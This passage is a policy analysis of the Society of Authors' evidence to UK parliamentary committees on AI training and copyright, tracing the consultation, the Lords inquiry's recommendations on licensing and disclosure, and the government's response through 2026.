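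On AI, the government said it wanted the "right balance" and would proceed "carefully but with a degree of urgency". It did not set the deadline for legislation that the committee had recommended, which would have done more than any other recommendation to change the negotiations.

### The Society's place in the Commons record

The Society is not known to have submitted written evidence to this work. In *Creator remuneration* (2023), its notice of the September hearing, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee called the hearing a "non-inquiry session", and UK Parliament's *Creator remuneration* lists no written evidence from anyone. The list may be incomplete, because Hollingworth told the MPs that he had submitted evidence to them, and the Society could have done the same. It is also unclear whether the April report cites the Society or Solomon by name. The committee's use of the CREATOR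 campaign shows that it took up the Alliance's proposals, but not whether Solomon's testimony persuaded it to.

It is also unclear whether anyone from the Society gave evidence at a later joint sitting on AI and copyright, which the culture committee held with the Commons science committee while the government's consultation was open. According to the House of Commons transcript, the committees invited Google and OpenAI, but both declined to appear in public during the consultation.

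The culture committee hardened its position in April 2025, in a report on British film and high-end television. It asked the government to require licences whenever developers use creative works to train AI models, according to SCL's *Select Committee report on British film and high-end television* (2025).

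## The Lords inquiry on AI and copyright, 2025–26

The consultation Vallance had announced ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The IPO offered four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, create a broad TDM exception for commercial use, or create one that rightsholders could opt out of. Ministers preferred the opt-out, with some transparency about training.

The government's consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of the 10,112 submitted through the online survey, 88% favoured requiring licences in all cases and 3% favoured the ministers' preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). Anyone could respond, and a large share of those who did were creators, so the result measures their opposition rather than public opinion.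 Most technology firms wanted an exception, with or without the opt-out.

Meanwhile, in the Lords debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, Baroness Kidron proposed amendments to reinforce how copyright law applies to AI and make developers disclose the copyright works they trained on. More than 400 people from the creative industries supported the amendments in a letter to the prime minister, while a group of AI founders, investors and academics called them a serious threat to Britain's AI prospects. Sir Chris Bryant, a minister for both the creative industries and data protection, accepted the intention of the amendments but said a data bill was the wrong place for them. The amendments failed, but as a compromise the 2025 Act required ministers to publish, by 19 March 2026, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

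The Lords committee began its own inquiry in November 2025, hoping to influence that report. It heard 21 witnesses, about half as many as in its inquiry on LLMs.

### What Ganley told peers

Anna Ganley told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the inquiry's first hearing, on 4 November, that copyright law needed no change. She said authors needed regulation and enforcement, because developers had used their books without permission or payment and few writers could pursue a company the size of Meta on their own.

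She also wanted compensation for works that developers had already scraped. Lord Knight of Weymouth asked how this would work for the "long tail" of small creators. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers replied that collecting societies were good at handling complexity and could work with firms that trace original works in AI outputs. That might help to divide a fund among creators, but it would not determine the fund's size.

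As evidence that developers could pay, Ganley cited licensing deals in publishing, including one by HarperCollins. She said such deals needed the author's consent and paid a single fee, because a model keeps what it has learned. But she also said developers had made these deals for material they could not scrape from the internet. Roxanne Carter of Google later made the same distinction, telling the committee that there was a market for archives and specialised datasets but that Google should not have to license what was freely available on the open web. The deals are therefore evidence that developers will pay for access, but not that they accept a duty to pay for copying.

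The Society's written evidence (AIC0003), as the committee quotes it, complicates Ganley's point about consent. It described authors who had found themselves opted into AI licences without learning who had used their books or how. The Society argued that training is a new right that authors do not automatically grant to publishers, and that a publisher that licenses it should keep only a share similar to an agent's commission. An author who had signed away every future use of a book would struggle to rely on that argument.

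Ganley said the Society and the Creators' Rights Alliance had written to more than 70 technology companies. Few replied, and most of those that did said they already had a lawful basis for using the material. In a letter, the Creators' Rights Alliance refused permission for AI use of its members' works and asked for full credit wherever a creator let a work remain in a system. The lack of replies proves little, because a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to discuss its data. The replies are more informative, because if companies believe they need no licence, better licensing schemes alone will not persuade them to buy one.

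When Baroness Fleet asked for specific recommendations, Ganley made five requests:

1. Mandatory disclosure of the specific materials that developers use to train AI models.
2. Auditable records of how they have collected and used personal data and copyright-protected data.
3. Transparency about how AI systems operate and make decisions.
4. Clear labelling of AI-generated outputs.
5. International consistency, to prevent fragmented regulation of a global technology.

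Payment for past use was not on this list, although Ganley had asked for it earlier.

### The figures on authors' incomes

Ganley said the median author earned £7,000 from book sales, citing the latest survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The Alliance had cited the same 2022 figure, which covers only authors whose main occupation is writing.

She also said that authors' earnings had fallen by 60% over 16 years. That period was 2006 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so generative AI can have contributed almost nothing to the fall. The figures show that authors had little income to spare when it arrived.

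Her other figures came from surveys and were about AI directly. She said that 86% of authors believed AI had already reduced their ability to earn, that over 57% no longer thought creative work would be a sustainable career, and that 93% of members called AI an existential threat to their employment. She said the first result came from surveys of members in 2024 and 2025. Neither her evidence nor the committee's report gives the number of replies or the wording of the questions, so readers cannot tell how far the wording encouraged these answers.

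Only the 86% figure concerns harm that has already happened, and the committee stated it more firmly than Ganley had. The committee wrote that authors "reported decreased earnings", whereas Ganley had spoken of their ability to earn. An author can feel less able to earn without yet having lost money.

The Society's earlier survey, in January 2024, received nearly 800 replies from members and other authors, according to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing* (2024). Even if every reply had come from a member, that would be under 7% of the membership. People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer such a survey, so the results probably overstate the share of all authors affected. Ganley told peers that over a third of illustrators had now lost commissions, up from a quarter in the 2024 survey. This increase may have occurred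 because the problem grew or because different people replied.

In Doran's figures, over 58% of the photographers surveyed had lost work to generative AI, yet average turnover had risen by 21% in two years, so lost commissions and lost income need to be measured separately. Ganley's evidence on translators is more persuasive than her percentages because it explains how the loss happens. The correction work that the Alliance described in 2023 pays less than a new translation.

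The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society surveyed more than 13,500 authors for its report "A Brave New World?", and 77% did not know whether developers had used their work, according to The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns*. This finding supports the case for disclosure but does not measure lost income. The similarly titled "Brave New World?", which the Independent Society of Musicians published in January 2026, estimated that musicians faced income cuts of 40% to 50%. The committee quoted this estimate, but it does not apply to authors.

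### Whether developers can disclose what they used

Ganley told peers that *Bartz v Anthropic*, an American class action by authors, had shown that "transparency is possible". In June 2025 the judge held that training a model on books was fair use under American law, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The committee's note on the case mentions the piracy and the settlement but leaves out the ruling on training, which went against the authors.

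The facts emerged because the authors sued and Anthropic had to produce evidence. The case shows that a developer can identify many of the books it has copied when a court requires it to. It does not show that developers will disclose this willingly, which helps Ganley's argument for a legal duty. It is also weak evidence of the cost of listing everything else in a training set, because files from a pirate library usually come with titles and authors, while a scraped web page may have neither.

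At the hearing, Viscount Colville of Culross said the committee had heard that listing every web address would be so heavy a burden on small developers that it would "thwart their growth". He asked whether anyone could trace data through every stage of a model's development. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association replied, "My understanding is yes, in short", but did not address the burden on small developers.

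AI companies pressed the objection to detailed source lists in later evidence. Carter said that listing sources by individual web address would amount to summarising the internet and would be "too vast, even for Google". OpenAI said detailed lists would expose trade secrets. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said it would be impossible for startups to provide that much detail.

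Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained campaigns for licensed training data, answered that AI companies normally kept detailed records, so disclosure involved "no extra process". This is too optimistic, because companies must still check their records and prepare them for publication. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz thought that listing every page would be demanding but that keeping records of data sources was feasible. Some members of the trade body techUK also thought that well-designed rules need not cost too much.

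### Inspiration, copying and the Getty ruling

Lord Knight put a more basic challenge to the witnesses on 4 November by asking why AI should be treated differently from people. A Silicon Valley investor had told him that people take in other people's work, draw inspiration from it and create something new, and that a problem arises only if they reproduce the original. Tom Kiehl of UK Music answered that it was "pure theft", which assumed the point in dispute. Meredith gave the better answer that a person who borrows a library book has lawful access to it, and the author is paid through public lending right. This answer works well against the use of pirated books, but is weaker where a company has bought a copy or found a page that its owner put online for free.

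Guadamuz saw the "intuitive appeal" of comparing training to learning but rejected the comparison as a guide to the law, because training involves copying on an industrial scale. His view carries extra weight because the committee lists him as a supporter of a commercial TDM exception. The committee agreed that training should not count as "learning" and said the large-scale copying involved "may therefore be characterised as reproduction", but left the final answer to the courts.

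Technology companies also argued that no single work contributes much to a model. Google said that models depend on the whole collection of works, and Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, put the contribution of any one item at "in effect, zero". If so, an individual fee would be tiny and expensive to collect. But the whole collection is valuable, so this supports collective licensing rather than paying nothing.

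On the day of Ganley's hearing, the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the finished image generator was not an infringing copy. The court did not rule on training because Getty had dropped that claim after accepting there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal. The appeal matters to authors because a win for Getty could make it unlawful to supply some foreign-trained models in Britain. In the same month as the High Court's ruling, a German court held that works memorised in a model's parameters could be infringing copies. That decision was also under appeal when the committee reported.

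### Whether an exception would bring investment

The companies' main economic argument was that Britain would lose AI investment without a commercial exception. Meta cited research by Europe Economics and Sinclair's trade body, which estimated that investment in 2025 would be $6.4 billion with an exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. In a survey for the same study, 66% of respondents said they would take projects abroad if other countries protected data mining and Britain did not. The respondents included developers and investors, who, like the Society's members, had a clear interest in the outcome. The study left out any losses to the creative industries.

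The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, found little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI firms based themselves elsewhere. The committee was not convinced that an exception would greatly expand the AI sector. It compared the sector's £12 billion contribution to the economy with £124 billion from the creative industries. Those totals do not show how much either sector would gain or lose from a change in the law.

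The Society also argued that developers would not be asking for a new exception if they thought existing ones covered training. This inference is too strong, because a company may believe it would win in court and still want a law that removes the legal risk.

### What the committee recommended

The report of 6 March 2026 was much closer to the Society's position than the committee's report on LLMs, which had accepted either opt-in or opt-out. The committee now called an exception with an opt-out "not a viable foundation" for UK policy. The table compares Ganley's five requests, and three other points from her evidence, with the committee's recommendations. Numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs.

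| What Ganley wanted | What the committee recommended | Outcome | Where it cites the Society on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of specific training materials | A legal duty on large developers to report in more detail than the EU requires, possibly with finer detail going to a regulator in confidence (116–118) | Changed | 46, in a footnote |
| Auditable records of personal and copyright data | Standard reports and a regulator to check them, but no specific duty to keep auditable records (117) | Changed | None |
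| Transparency about how AI systems operate and decide | No general duty, though developers might have to disclose training methods in confidence (118) | Left out | None |
| Labelling of AI outputs | Ministers should consider a law covering wholly AI-generated content (203) | Changed | 188 |
| International consistency | Work with other countries on disclosure, and globally aligned labelling standards (116, 203) | Adopted | None |
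| No change to copyright law | No exception with an opt-out, and no reform that removes the incentive to license (39, 177) | Adopted | 66, in a footnote, and 171 |
| Payment for past use | No scheme; the courts may be the only practical route to damages (57) | Left out | 52 |
| Licensing | Licences as the normal rule, and a possible right to payment that creators could not sign away (71, 228) | Adopted and extended | 222 |

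In paragraphs 40 and 42, the committee also used the Society's evidence to describe the harm to authors. The committee's most useful change to Ganley's requests may be confidential disclosure. An author could ask a regulator whether a developer had used her book, and the developer would not have to publish its whole dataset. This would answer much of the objection about trade secrets. However, the committee did not name a regulator, and Liz Kendall, the science secretary, had suggested that Ofcom, the communications regulator, might lack the resources.

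Sinclair told the committee that British disclosure rules would achieve little because developers were not training their models in the UK. The committee replied that the rules should in principle cover every model available in Britain, wherever it was trained. Meta warned that strict rules could discourage companies from releasing models, and the committee asked ministers to limit that risk.

The committee left authors to take legal action over past use of their work, which Ganley had called unrealistic for individuals. It acknowledged that suing was often too expensive and that creators struggled to prove what developers had copied. Disclosure might help them prove it, but a British court might still be unable to act on copying done in another country.

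### The government's position

Ministers had begun to back away from an opt-out before the committee reported. Kendall described a "reset", and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said the government had no "workable opt-out proposal on the table". The committee asked the government to immediately rule out an exception with an opt-out, as Australia had ruled out a broad exception in October 2025, and to make a final decision on policy within 12 months.

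On 18 March 2026 the government published the report and economic assessment required by the Data Act, SCL reports. The *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* also considers digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, and works made by computers. In a statement the same day, Kendall said it would "take time to get this right", according to Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing*.

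The government's response to the committee on 15 May largely repeated what it had said in March, according to Slaughter and May. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* notes that the government had no current plans to amend copyright legislation. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the committee, welcomed confirmation that ministers no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). This was weaker than the promise she had sought, because the government could still return to that option.

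The law therefore stayed as Ganley wanted, but without the disclosure duties she thought authors needed to enforce it. It is unclear whether ministers changed their position between May and December 2026. The committee's deadline for a final decision is March 2027.
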